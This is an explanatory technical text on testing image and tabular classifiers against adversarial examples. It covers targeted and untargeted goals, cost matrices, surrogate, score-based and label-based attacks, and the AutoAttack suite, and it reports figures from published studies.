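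| Attack | Measure of change | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Number of pixels changed | 48 (100%) | 410 (100%) | 5,200 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | Euclidean distance | 0.32 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) | 2.22 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | Largest change to any value | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| Fast gradient sign, repeated in small steps | Largest change to any value | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
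| Fast gradient sign, one step | Largest change to any value | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |

The added difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the tester measures change to the input. The hardest target requires more than a hundred times as much change as the easiest when the tester counts altered pixels, but two and a half times as much when the tester measures the largest change to any single value.

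The one-step attack is misleading in a different way. A single step in a fixed direction is enough to leave the region of the correct label, but it hardly ever lands on a chosen label among 999. Someone who ran only this attack with random targets would report a 2% success rate, even though Carlini and Wagner's attack steered the same network to the chosen label for every image. The rate is low because the attack is weak, not because the network is strong. This weakness doesn't show with the easiest target, where the one-step attack succeeds every time.

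Carlini and Wagner approximated the best and worst cases with 100 randomly chosen targets, because trying all 999 wrong labels for every image would have taken too long. A random sample of that size has only about a one in ten chance of including the nearest class, so the easiest target was probably easier than the best case found this way.

### Which goal a test should use

The case for untargeted testing is strongest when someone claims that a defence works, meaning that no permitted change makes the model err. A single wrong label of any kind refutes that claim. Because the untargeted goal is the easiest for the attacker, it is the strictest test for the defence. Untargeted testing also needs only one attack per input instead of one for every wrong label, and the tester does not have to guess what an attacker would want.

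Targeted testing is useful because the nearest wrong class is often harmless. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a terrier can succeed if the network names a similar terrier, a mistake a person might make without any attack. A 100% success rate made up of such errors would not worry most owners of the system. The choice of target matters even with ten classes. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits to withstand small changes. They then tried to certify the results, which means proving that no change of the allowed size can produce a given wrong digit. They could not certify 10% of the 9s against being read as a 4, which looks similar, but they failed to certify only 0.26% of the 1s against being read as a 9.

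A targeted success also shows that the attacker controls the outcome. Melis and colleagues contrast a known terrorist, who wants a surveillance camera to misidentify him as anyone else, with someone who wants to impersonate a particular user. An untargeted test suits the surveillance case but would reveal very little about the security of a face-recognition lock, since most wrong identities may not open the door.

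An untargeted goal is the stricter test of a defence, while a targeted goal using the label that is hardest to reach is the stricter test of an attack. Carlini and Wagner, who were presenting new attacks, left untargeted attacks out of their study because they considered them less powerful. A paper can make its own method look better by choosing the easier goal. Carlini and colleagues recommend running both kinds of attack and stating which one produced each result.

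### Giving errors different costs

The owner of a traffic-sign classifier cares about more than one wrong label, but not about all of them equally. Zhang and Evans propose a middle ground between targeted and untargeted goals, using a cost matrix *C* in which the entry *C*<sub>jk</sub> is the harm done if an attacker gets an input of class *j* classified as class *k*. An entry of zero means the error is harmless.

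The test is untargeted if every wrong label in the matrix has the value 1, and it has a single target if only one column contains ones. The matrix can also express goals in between, such as making the system mistake any vehicle for any animal.

Zhang and Evans define two measures. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of inputs for which an error with a non-zero cost may be within reach. The robust cost also takes the size of the costs into account. Written with the distances used above, it is

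$$\text{robust cost}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{t\ne y_i}C_{y_i t}\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[d_t(x_i)\le\varepsilon\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if label *t* is within the budget for input *i* and 0 if it is not. *N* counts only inputs whose class has at least one costly error.

Suppose that misclassifying any of the four stop signs as "yield" has a cost of 1, and misclassifying it as "speed limit 80" has a cost of 10. With a budget of 0.65, an attacker can turn photograph 1 into "yield" and photographs 2 and 3 into "speed limit 80", but cannot change the classification of photograph 4. The robust cost is (1 + 10 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 5.25. If the owner instead gives "yield" a cost of zero, the cost-sensitive robust error is 50%, while the untargeted success rate is 75%.

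The formula may overstate the harm of a single attack because it adds up the harm from every wrong label an attacker could produce, although only one can be produced at a time. For an input that can become either "yield" or "speed limit 80", the formula gives 11, but a single attack does at most 10 units of harm. Using the largest value instead of the sum would avoid this.

Zhang and Evans used the matrix mainly to train networks, adding a penalty for each costly error that they could not rule out with a certificate. They compared the results with those of a network trained to resist all errors equally. When only misreading a 4 as a 9 had a cost, the share of 4s without a certificate against that error fell from 10.08% to 1.02%, and the share of unaltered digits misread fell from 3.39% to 3.00%. When the costly error was misreading any other digit as a 1, the number of uncertified digits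 fell from 198 to 12.

They also modelled a forger who alters the amount on a cheque. Only changes to a larger digit had a cost, equal to the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 cost 64 and turning it into a 2 cost 1. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the share of cat images without a certificate against being misclassified as planes fell from 9.30% to 2.60%.

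The gains were smaller when more errors had a cost. With costs on every misclassification of an odd digit, the uncertified share fell only from 14.45% to 9.97%. This would be expected if the method works by concentrating a network's limited capacity on a few errors. Zhang and Evans call both collections toy datasets and say that certified training does not yet extend to realistic systems.

A tester can use a cost matrix with any type of classifier, without certificates or special training, by running ordinary targeted attacks to see which labels are reachable and then weighting the results with the matrix. This underestimates the cost because attacks miss some possible errors, whereas counting every error that certificates don't rule out overestimates it because some of those errors are impossible.

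The matrix is only as accurate as the owner's knowledge of what attackers want. If the owner assigns a zero to an error that looks harmless, the result leaves that error out. Reporting the untargeted success rate next to the robust cost would guard against this, since the untargeted rate does not depend on anyone's estimate of harm.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

Before researchers applied the word "targeted" to labels, it described the attacker's choice of inputs. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) summarises a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues published in 2006, in which an attack is targeted if the attacker has particular inputs in mind and indiscriminate if any input will do. Biggio and colleagues adopted the distinction in their framework for testing classifiers, as a range from one or a few specific inputs to a wider set. *Security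 Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) applies it to a detector of malicious PDF files, where an attack is targeted if it concerns one PDF exploit and indiscriminate if it concerns a set of possible exploits.

In this older sense, a spammer who wants one particular message delivered is carrying out a targeted attack. In the newer sense, an attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. A two-class filter has only one wrong label for each message, so the attacker has no choice of label.

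Biggio and Roli keep the two ideas apart by giving each its own name. Attack specificity concerns the inputs and can be targeted or indiscriminate. Error specificity concerns the outputs: an attack is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. The two vary independently, as these examples show:

| | Error-generic (any wrong label) | Error-specific (one chosen label) |
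|---|---|---|
| **Targeted (particular inputs)** | One wanted man avoids recognition by a camera | One intruder passes as a particular employee |
| **Indiscriminate (any input)** | A sticker makes any road sign unreadable to the classifier | A sticker makes any road sign read as "speed limit 80" |

Melis and colleagues use the same names for the same reason, to avoid confusion with the earlier taxonomy. The shorter names remained in use. Carlini and Wagner, Carlini and colleagues, and ETSI all call an attack targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives. Carlini and colleagues also mention the term "source-target misclassification", which has the advantage of naming both classes. The older sense remains in work on poisoning, where a "targeted" attack usually aims at particular inputs.

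Some authors use these terms more loosely. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) describes targeted attacks as those that make a system do a specific action and untargeted attacks as those that cause general harm without a specific goal. The definition of targeted attacks works well for agents, which perform actions instead of choosing labels. The definition of untargeted attacks is harder to use in a test, because the tester has to decide which outcomes count as "general harm", whereas an untargeted attack on a classifier has an exact condition for success.

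## Attacks that need only the model's outputs

After setting a rule for success, the tester must search for an altered input that satisfies it. A random forest has no useful gradient, and a remote service doesn't expose its gradient, but both return an output for every input. An attack that needs only those outputs can therefore run on almost any classifier.

Attacks that need only the model's outputs fall into three families. Transfer attacks prepare the altered input on a surrogate model and then try it on the model under test. Score-based attacks query the model under test and measure how its confidence changes. Label-based attacks also query it but see only its final answer. Most of the figures below come from tests of image classifiers between 2016 and 2020. They are useful for comparing how difficult different attack goals are, but they don't measure how well current models resist attack.

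### Transfer from a surrogate model

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, described an attack for testers who see only labels and have no large training set. The tester starts with a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten pictures of each digit, and repeats three steps:

1. Send every input in the set to the model under test and record the labels.
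2. Train a surrogate, for instance a small neural network, on the labelled inputs.
3. Add a shifted copy of every input to the set.

The shift takes each input in a direction in which the surrogate's score changes quickly, because the surrogate needs more examples there to learn where one label gives way to another:

$$S_{\rho+1}=S_\rho\cup\{x+\lambda\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x F_{h(x)}(x)) : x\in S_\rho\}$$

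Here *S*<sub>ρ</sub> is the set after ρ rounds, *h*(*x*) the label from the model under test, *F*<sub>h(x)</sub> the surrogate's score for that label, and λ the size of the shift. Papernot and colleagues tried adding random noise instead, but the surrogates failed to learn from it.

The set doubles in every round, so 100 inputs become 102,400 after ten rounds, and each one requires a query. Papernot and colleagues reduce the number of queries by letting the set double for three rounds and then extending it from only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round. Ten rounds then take 100 · 2³ + 400 · 7 = 3,600 queries.

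Once the surrogate is ready, the tester runs a gradient attack on it and submits the altered inputs to the model under test. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained for them without revealing how. They built one surrogate starting from 150 digits in a standard collection, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered with it. They built another starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After about 6,400 queries, this surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier still misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered with it, so a surrogate evidently doesn't have to be accurate for the attack to work.

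Amazon's hosted classifier misread 96.19% of altered digits and Google's misread 88.94%, after an attack that used only 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate. These rates need some discounting because both classifiers also misread about 8% of unaltered digits, and some of those errors probably count as successes. The attack could also change every pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change.

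All these attacks were untargeted, and the distribution of wrong labels was very uneven. As the budget grew, MetaMind's classifier labeled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s. At a budget of 0.25, it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s, which would suit an attacker who wanted that label but not one who wanted the 3s classified as 1s.

To make the attack targeted, the tester changes the loss on the surrogate so that the search moves the input toward the chosen label. This is easy to do, but the attack often fails to transfer because the changed input must land in the chosen label's region in both the surrogate and the model under test. For an untargeted attack to transfer, the input only has to leave the correct region in both models.

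*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu et al., 2017) found that untargeted adversarial examples transferred easily between large image classifiers, but targeted ones almost never produced the attacker's chosen label on the new model. Many more did when the attack optimized them against several surrogate models at once.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measured the same gap on two smaller image datasets, the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. They gave the surrogate the same architecture as the model under test, which favours transfer. The table compares their ZOO attack, which queries the model under test directly, with two attacks on the surrogate.

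| Attack | Digits, untargeted | Digits, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, fast gradient sign | 40.6% | 7.48% | 76.1% | 11.48% |
| Surrogate, Carlini and Wagner | 33.3% | 26.74% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |

Each image in both collections has nine possible wrong labels. If the fast gradient sign method's untargeted errors on digits had been spread evenly across those nine, each label would have come up about 4.5% of the time. The targeted success rate was 7.48%, not much higher, so aiming at a label achieved very little. Carlini and Wagner's attack did steer digits toward the chosen label, since it kept most of its success when the goal changed from any wrong label to a specific one. Chen and colleagues had set it to continue until the surrogate was confidently wrong, which leaves some margin for differences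 between the surrogate and the model under attack.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3. When digits were then altered on a surrogate within the same limit, the surrogate misread 93.55% of them, but the classifier misread only 1.31%. From the 1.31% alone, a tester can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the surrogate was a poor match. Attacks that query the model under test throughout the search avoid this ambiguity.

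### Estimating the gradient from scores

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, replaces the gradient with measurements. The tester raises one input value by a tiny step *s*, lowers it by the same step, and compares the loss *L* at the two points:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+s\,e_i)-L(x-s\,e_i)}{2s}$$

where *e*<sub>i</sub> means that only value *i* changes. Chen and colleagues used a step of 0.0001. Their untargeted loss is the logarithm of the correct label's score minus the logarithm of the best other score. For the photograph that scores 0.90 for "stop" and 0.06 for "speed limit 80", it is about 2.7081. If raising a pixel value changes it to 2.7082 and lowering the value changes it to 2.7080, the estimated slope is 0.0002 / 0.0002 = 1, so the attack should lower that value.

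The attack uses the logarithms of the scores because a well-trained network often assigns nearly all its confidence to one label, which leaves the other scores too small to guide a search. In a targeted attack, the loss is the logarithm of the highest score among the other labels minus the logarithm of the chosen label's score. The attack also penalizes distance from the original image and keeps reducing that distance after it succeeds.

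Estimating each slope takes two queries. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values, so one full gradient would need 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO instead picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes, changes those values and picks again. For large images, it first searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the image. It can later refine the pattern and concentrate on the areas that have changed most.

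Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 150 photographs, with a limit of 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries, per photograph. The attacks succeeded on 88.9% of them. The altered images were about three times as far from the originals as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses real gradients.

The only targeted result reported is for a photograph of a bagel, which had resisted the untargeted attack. The target label was "grand piano", which the network had given a score of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. This shows that a targeted attack is possible on a hard image, but a success rate can't be estimated from one photograph.

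ZOO needs scores that respond to tiny changes in the input, because it estimates a slope from the scores of two nearly identical inputs. If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, the two scores will usually be identical and the estimated slope will be zero. The attack then makes no progress, and a careless tester may record the model as robust.

### Random search on scores

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids estimating gradients by using a form of random search, a method from the 1960s that makes a random change and keeps it if the loss falls.

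The version that limits the largest change to any value starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each iteration, it picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour channel inside it up or down by the maximum allowed. It then queries the model once for the new scores and keeps the square only if the loss is lower. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at about 67 pixels wide on a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

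Andriushchenko and colleagues used different losses for untargeted and targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks, the loss is the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score, as in Melis and colleagues' function. They found that the targeted version of this loss wasted queries. Their explanation is that when there are 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing. For example, one square might lower the score for "yield", and the next might lower "no entry" but raise "yield" again, so the changes tend to cancel out. For targeted attacks they used cross-entropy instead, which takes all the scores into account at once.

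The table compares ZOO and Square Attack on Inception v3. ZOO has no fixed perturbation budget, so its entry gives the average Euclidean distance of its successful untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Budget | Untargeted success | Untargeted queries | Targeted success | Targeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | None (average distance 1.2) | 88.9% | Up to about 384,000 | One photograph | About 3.9 million |
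| Square Attack, largest change | 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 on average | 100% | 4,584 on average |
| Square Attack, Euclidean distance | 5 | 92.9% | 1,100 on average | 66.5% | 19,794 on average |

When the budget limited the largest change, a successful targeted attack took on average 23 times as many queries as a successful untargeted one. The ratio for a given image can be higher or lower, since the targets were random and the averages cover only successful attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 60,000 or 100,000 for targeted ones. If they had set the limit at 10,000 for both, some of the successful targeted attacks would have failed, and the network would have looked more resistant than it is.

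Square Attack needs far fewer queries than ZOO, but the comparison isn't quite fair because ZOO uses queries to make the change small, whereas Square Attack stops at the first success within its distance budget. Its Euclidean budget of 5 is also about four times the average distance that ZOO reached.

The average number of queries doesn't show how easy some images are to attack. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half the photographs. It is therefore useful to report the median with the average.

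Random search can also find weaknesses that a gradient attack misses. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose gradients are known to mislead attacks when the Euclidean size of the change to each image is limited. With a limit of 2, a standard gradient attack with 100 random restarts left 59.8% of the digits correctly classified, while a single run of Square Attack, which uses random search, left 16.7%. Three other attacks that use only scores left between 80% and 96%, so avoiding gradients was not enough to make an attack strong.

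The search loop works on any model that returns scores, but the squares were designed for images. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, scan a picture with small square filters, and a solid square disturbs many of these filters at once. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels instead, the average number of queries on a third network rose from 73 to 339. Squares don't apply to a loan application, so a tester would have to find other changes that suit the data, such as altering a few related fields together. Until someone has tuned those changes, the attack may do poorly on loan data more because it doesn't suit the data than because the model is robust.

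The Euclidean version has a plainer weakness. It failed on 33.5% of the targeted attacks, while two competing methods failed on about 25%.

### Using only the label

If the model returns only a label, such as "stop", most small changes to the input leave the label the same, so the tester can't tell whether they helped. Label-based attacks avoid this problem by starting from an input that already gets a wrong label and moving it towards the original.

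According to ETSI, Boundary Attack (proposed by Brendel and colleagues in 2017) first adds a large random disturbance to the image until the label changes, then reduces the disturbance until the image is close to the boundary between two labels. It then moves along the boundary by repeatedly proposing a random sideways step and a small step towards the original image, keeping each new image only if the label is still wrong.

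HopSkipJump, from 2019, uses the labels to estimate a direction. One iteration has three parts. The attack first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the original and the current altered image. Ten halvings reduce a gap of 8 to less than 0.01, at one query each. It then tries *B* small random steps *u*<sub>b</sub> of length *r* from that point *x*′ and averages them:

$$v=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x'+r\,u_b)\,u_b$$

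where φ is +1 if the attack's goal is met at that point and −1 if it isn't. Steps that lead to the wrong label count forwards and the others count backwards, so *v* points roughly away from the boundary, into the region of the wrong label. Finally the attack moves some way along *v* and returns to halving, now from a better position. With 100 random steps and 10 halvings, 50 iterations would take about 5,500 queries.

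Both attacks need only two changes for a targeted goal. They must check whether the label is "speed limit 80" instead of whether it is anything but "stop", and they must start from an input with that label, such as a photograph of a speed-limit sign. Each attack then gradually changes this photograph to look like the stop sign while the classifier still outputs "speed limit 80".

This way of searching makes success rates misleading. The attack starts from an image that already gets a label the attacker wants, so its success rate is 100% unless the test limits how far the altered image may differ from the original. The useful measure is how close the altered image is to the original after a given number of queries. A targeted attack that runs out of queries early may return an image that still shows a speed-limit sign, which the classifier has labelled correctly.

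When a model gives varying answers to the same input, a single wrong answer makes the binary search for the decision boundary keep the wrong half of the interval. The search can also settle on a part of the boundary far from the part nearest the original input, which matters especially for tree models.

With inputs other than images, it can also be hard to turn an attack's result back into a real input. *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), by the security firm SpecterOps, describes this problem in attacks on detectors of disguised PowerShell scripts. The detectors read a list of measurements taken from each script. HopSkipJump returns an altered list, but it may be impossible to write a working script with exactly those measurements. The article's remedy, which follows Microsoft's Counterfit, is to let the attack choose among edits that keep the script working and to measure the script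 again after each choice. The search algorithm stays the same, but someone has to draw up a list of edits for each kind of data.

### Tree ensembles as a test of independence

Tree ensembles, such as random forests, are a good test of whether these attacks are independent of model type, because an ensemble's output changes only when an input value crosses a threshold.

ZOO's tiny steps almost never cross a threshold, so nearly all its estimated slopes are zero. Random search works better because its steps are large, though it needs scores that differ between the two sides of a threshold. Label-based attacks run unchanged because they don't rely on gradual changes in the output.

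A decision tree can be hard to copy with a surrogate yet easy to fool with examples made for other models. When Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates on the labels of a single decision tree, the surrogates agreed with the tree on only 34% to 63% of test digits, depending on the method, compared with 65% to 89% for a neural network. But Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that a tree was the easiest model to fool with transferred examples. It misread 87.42% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression. Depending on which model the examples were made for, the tree's error rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, compared with 0.82% to 38.27% for a neural network.

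The two findings are compatible. In the second experiment, the source models had learned from 50,000 correctly labelled digits and did not imitate the tree. A single tree depends on a few pixels at a time, and a large change to the whole image can easily push some of those pixels over a threshold. A tester should therefore also try random changes of the same size to see how much of the error rate comes from the surrogate.

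SpecterOps tested how well attacks transfer to three detectors: logistic regression, a four-layer neural network and an ensemble of trees built with the LightGBM library, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The author ran HopSkipJump on several surrogates, including a random forest, and tried the altered samples on the detectors, of which the LightGBM ensemble resisted best.

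The other tree-based surrogates agreed with LightGBM most often, but samples generated on a neural network surrogate fooled it most often. The author had used a fast gradient method on that network because HopSkipJump had not produced enough samples, so the result may be due to the attack rather than the surrogate. When the author continued with the most promising surrogates, those surrogates classified the altered scripts as harmless, but the detector still flagged them.

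A tester with full access to a tree ensemble can use an exact solver to find out how much an output-only attack misses. The solver represents every threshold test as a yes-or-no variable, requires each tree to end in exactly one leaf, and looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the leaves add up to a wrong label or, for a targeted attack, the chosen label. This gives the true minimum, which testers rarely have for a neural network. However, the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees.

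A label-based attack can overstate a forest's resistance by a factor of five, even in a small example. Three trees vote on a loan application with two values, *a* and *b*, both 0.50. One tree accepts if *a* is above 0.55, another if *b* is above 0.58, and the third if *a* is above 0.90. Acceptance takes two votes. The attack might start from an accepted application with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.50 and reduce *a* to just above 0.90, a change of 0.40 from the original application. Small changes to *b* don't affect the decision there, so the attack stops without altering *b*. An exact solver would raise *a* to just above 0.55 and *b* to just above 0.58, making the largest change 0.08.

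Results on real data give a rough idea of how much knowing the thresholds helps an attacker. The attack that Papernot and colleagues designed for trees changed the digits by 1.05% on average, while their attacks on the neural network, logistic regression and the support vector machine changed them by 11.5%. They fixed the 11.5% in advance, so smaller changes might also have transferred.

A label-based attack can find a valid failure on any tree ensemble, but the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that causes a failure. An organisation that owns the ensemble can run the exact solver on a few inputs, or on a smaller version of the ensemble, to see how far the two distances differ.

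### ETSI's table of techniques

ETSI's overview oversimplifies the goals of the attacks in this section, as it does for the fast gradient sign method.

| Technique | Goal in ETSI's table | Goals in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate models | Targeted | Untargeted (Papernot and colleagues) |
| ZOO | Targeted | Both |
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | Both |
| Square Attack | Untargeted | Both |

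HopSkipJump isn't in the table. A tester who took the table's marks literally would never run Square Attack with a chosen label, although it reached the chosen label on every photograph in the largest-change test. The tester would also expect surrogates to be good at targeted attacks, where they were weakest.

Other entries in ETSI's table need checking too. The table rates Square Attack's query efficiency "low" and ZOO's "medium", but the document's text describes Square Attack's as high, and the measurements on Inception v3 support the text. The table also lists universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a model on most inputs, as needing no knowledge of the model. However, ETSI says the method computes them with DeepFool, which the table lists as needing full knowledge. A tester with only query access could run the method only on a surrogate model.

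## Combining attacks into one evaluation and checking that they are strong enough

A single attack can miss errors that another attack finds. Square Attack, for example, fooled the model on many images of digits where a gradient attack with 100 random restarts had failed. Testers therefore run several attacks on the same model and combine the results, but the combined figure is only as reliable as the attacks used. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences were soon shown to contain incorrect or incomplete tests.

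### Measuring success at one budget and at many

Attack success rate and robust accuracy are complementary measures of the same test. If 400 of 1,000 photographs still get the correct label after an attack, robust accuracy is 40%. The attack success rate is then 60%, but only if it counts all 1,000 photographs, including those the classifier mislabelled before the attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) includes these photographs, treating each as needing a change of size zero.

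Both measures apply to one budget only. The security evaluation curve shows robust accuracy at every budget:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big]$$

where *d*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the smallest change the attack found that gives input *i* a wrong label. For the four stop-sign photographs with distances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, the curve starts at 100%. It drops to 75% at a budget of 0.3, to 50% at 0.4, to 25% at 0.6 and to zero at 0.9.

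The area under the whole curve equals the average distance, here 0.55, and gives a single figure that doesn't depend on a chosen budget. However, classifiers with similar areas can perform very differently at a particular budget. Suppose a second classifier has a distance of 0.5 for all four photographs, which makes its area slightly smaller. At a budget of 0.45, the second classifier gets every photograph right and the first gets only half right. At 0.55, the second gets none right and the first still gets half. A paper that reported results at only one budget could therefore rank either classifier first, depending on the budget chosen.

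A targeted curve uses the distance to the chosen label instead, and it never lies below the untargeted curve. For either goal, attacks that look for the smallest change produce the whole curve in one run, since the tester only has to sort the distances. Attacks that work within a fixed budget need a new run for every point. As a shortcut, Carlini and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest budget that works on each input by repeatedly halving the range of budgets.

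### Combining results input by input

Suppose a classifier labels ten inputs correctly and a tester tries three attacks within the same budget. The first attack causes it to misclassify inputs 1, 2 and 3, the second inputs 3 and 4, and the third only input 5. Robust accuracy is 70%, 80% and 90% when each attack is evaluated separately, but 50% when they are combined, because together they succeed on five different inputs.

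The average of the three results, 80%, has no useful meaning, because an attacker doesn't pick a method at random. Even the lowest single result, 70%, assumes that the attacker must use the same method on every input. A real attacker can try all three on each input and keep whichever works, so the tester should do the same:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a}c_a(x_i)\ \le\ \min_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_a(x_i)$$

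Here *c*<sub>a</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if the classifier still labels input *i* correctly after attack *a* and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is the combined result and the right side is the result of the best single attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends the combined figure. Carlini and colleagues add that it prevents meaningless comparisons in which defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another. They also say the best single attack often comes very close to the combined result in practice. The ten-input example therefore exaggerates the usual gain.

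The tester can save time by running each attack only on the inputs that no earlier attack has broken. The three attacks then handle ten, seven and six inputs instead of ten each. The order affects the running time but not the final figure, provided the attacks involve no randomness. It also affects how many inputs each attack breaks, so these counts are not a fair way to rank the attacks.

All the attacks must share one threat model. If one attack may change each pixel by up to 0.1 and another by up to 0.3, the combined figure does not correspond to any single attacker.

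### The four attacks in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. It counts an input as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it.

| Attack | Direction of the search | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted | Gradients |
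| Auto-PGD with a rescaled loss | Targeted at nine labels in turn | Gradients |
| FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change | Targeted at nine labels in turn | Gradients |
| Square Attack, the random search on scores | Untargeted | Scores |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the fast gradient sign step many times. After each step, it moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. Its success depends heavily on the step size, which testers usually choose by hand and keep fixed.

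Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs, starting at twice the budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since.

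The rescaled loss deals with a flaw in cross-entropy. A network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the network's answers. But it can push the top score so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, and the attack then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio:

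$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the logit for label *i*, and *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest logits. If "stop" has a logit of 6, "speed limit 80" has 4 and "yield" has 1, the loss is −(6 − 4) / (6 − 1) = −0.4. Logits of 600, 400 and 100 give the same value. The loss turns positive when a wrong label overtakes "stop".

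The formula needs the third-highest logit, and the targeted version also uses the fourth-highest. A spam filter with two labels has neither, so a tester would have to replace this part of the suite before running the suite on such a filter.

### Why targeted searches measure untargeted robustness

AutoAttack measures untargeted robustness, but two of its attacks target particular labels. Targeted attacks can be used this way because the smallest change that causes any misclassification is the smallest of the changes needed to reach each wrong label. In a dataset with ten classes, nine targeted searches cover every wrong label.

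This design is partly meant to save time and memory. Untargeted FAB needs gradients for all the classes at every step, which takes too much of both when there are 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct label and the target, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the number of classes.

Targeted searches also found more errors on models that classify photographs. Croce and Hein compared both versions on 36 such models, and the targeted version of Auto-PGD left a lower robust accuracy on 35 of them. The largest gap was on a model whose robust accuracy was 48.41% after untargeted attacks and 35.93% after targeted ones. For FAB, the targeted version did better on 29 of 32 models. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted versions, which ran nine times per photograph, once for each target, while the untargeted ones had five restarts. The untargeted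 versions did better on most of the nine models that classify handwritten digits.

With 1,000 classes, nine targets cover less than 1% of the wrong labels. AutoAttack sensibly picks the nine wrong labels that score highest on the unaltered image, but the highest-scoring one isn't always the one that takes the smallest change to reach. The two untargeted attacks partly make up for this, since they can end on any label.

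The suite gives little information about specific target classes. Once one attack has made the model classify a photograph of a stop sign as "yield", the later attacks skip that photograph, so the tester never learns whether they could have made the model classify it as "speed limit 80". An owner who cares about that error, or who wants to apply a cost matrix, has to run the targeted attacks separately on every photograph.

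### What AutoAttack did to published figures

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from papers that proposed defences. For all but one model, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those. One digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from a published 64.25% to zero. Some of the papers had tested only part of the data, so differences of a point or two may not mean much. For the one model where AutoAttack did no better, its result was within 0.03 points of that from a test that had used 180 restarts.

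The table shows four models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each model is named after the researchers whose paper introduced it. The attacks could change each colour value by at most about 3% of its range. The entries are the percentages of photographs still classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four | Published |
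|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
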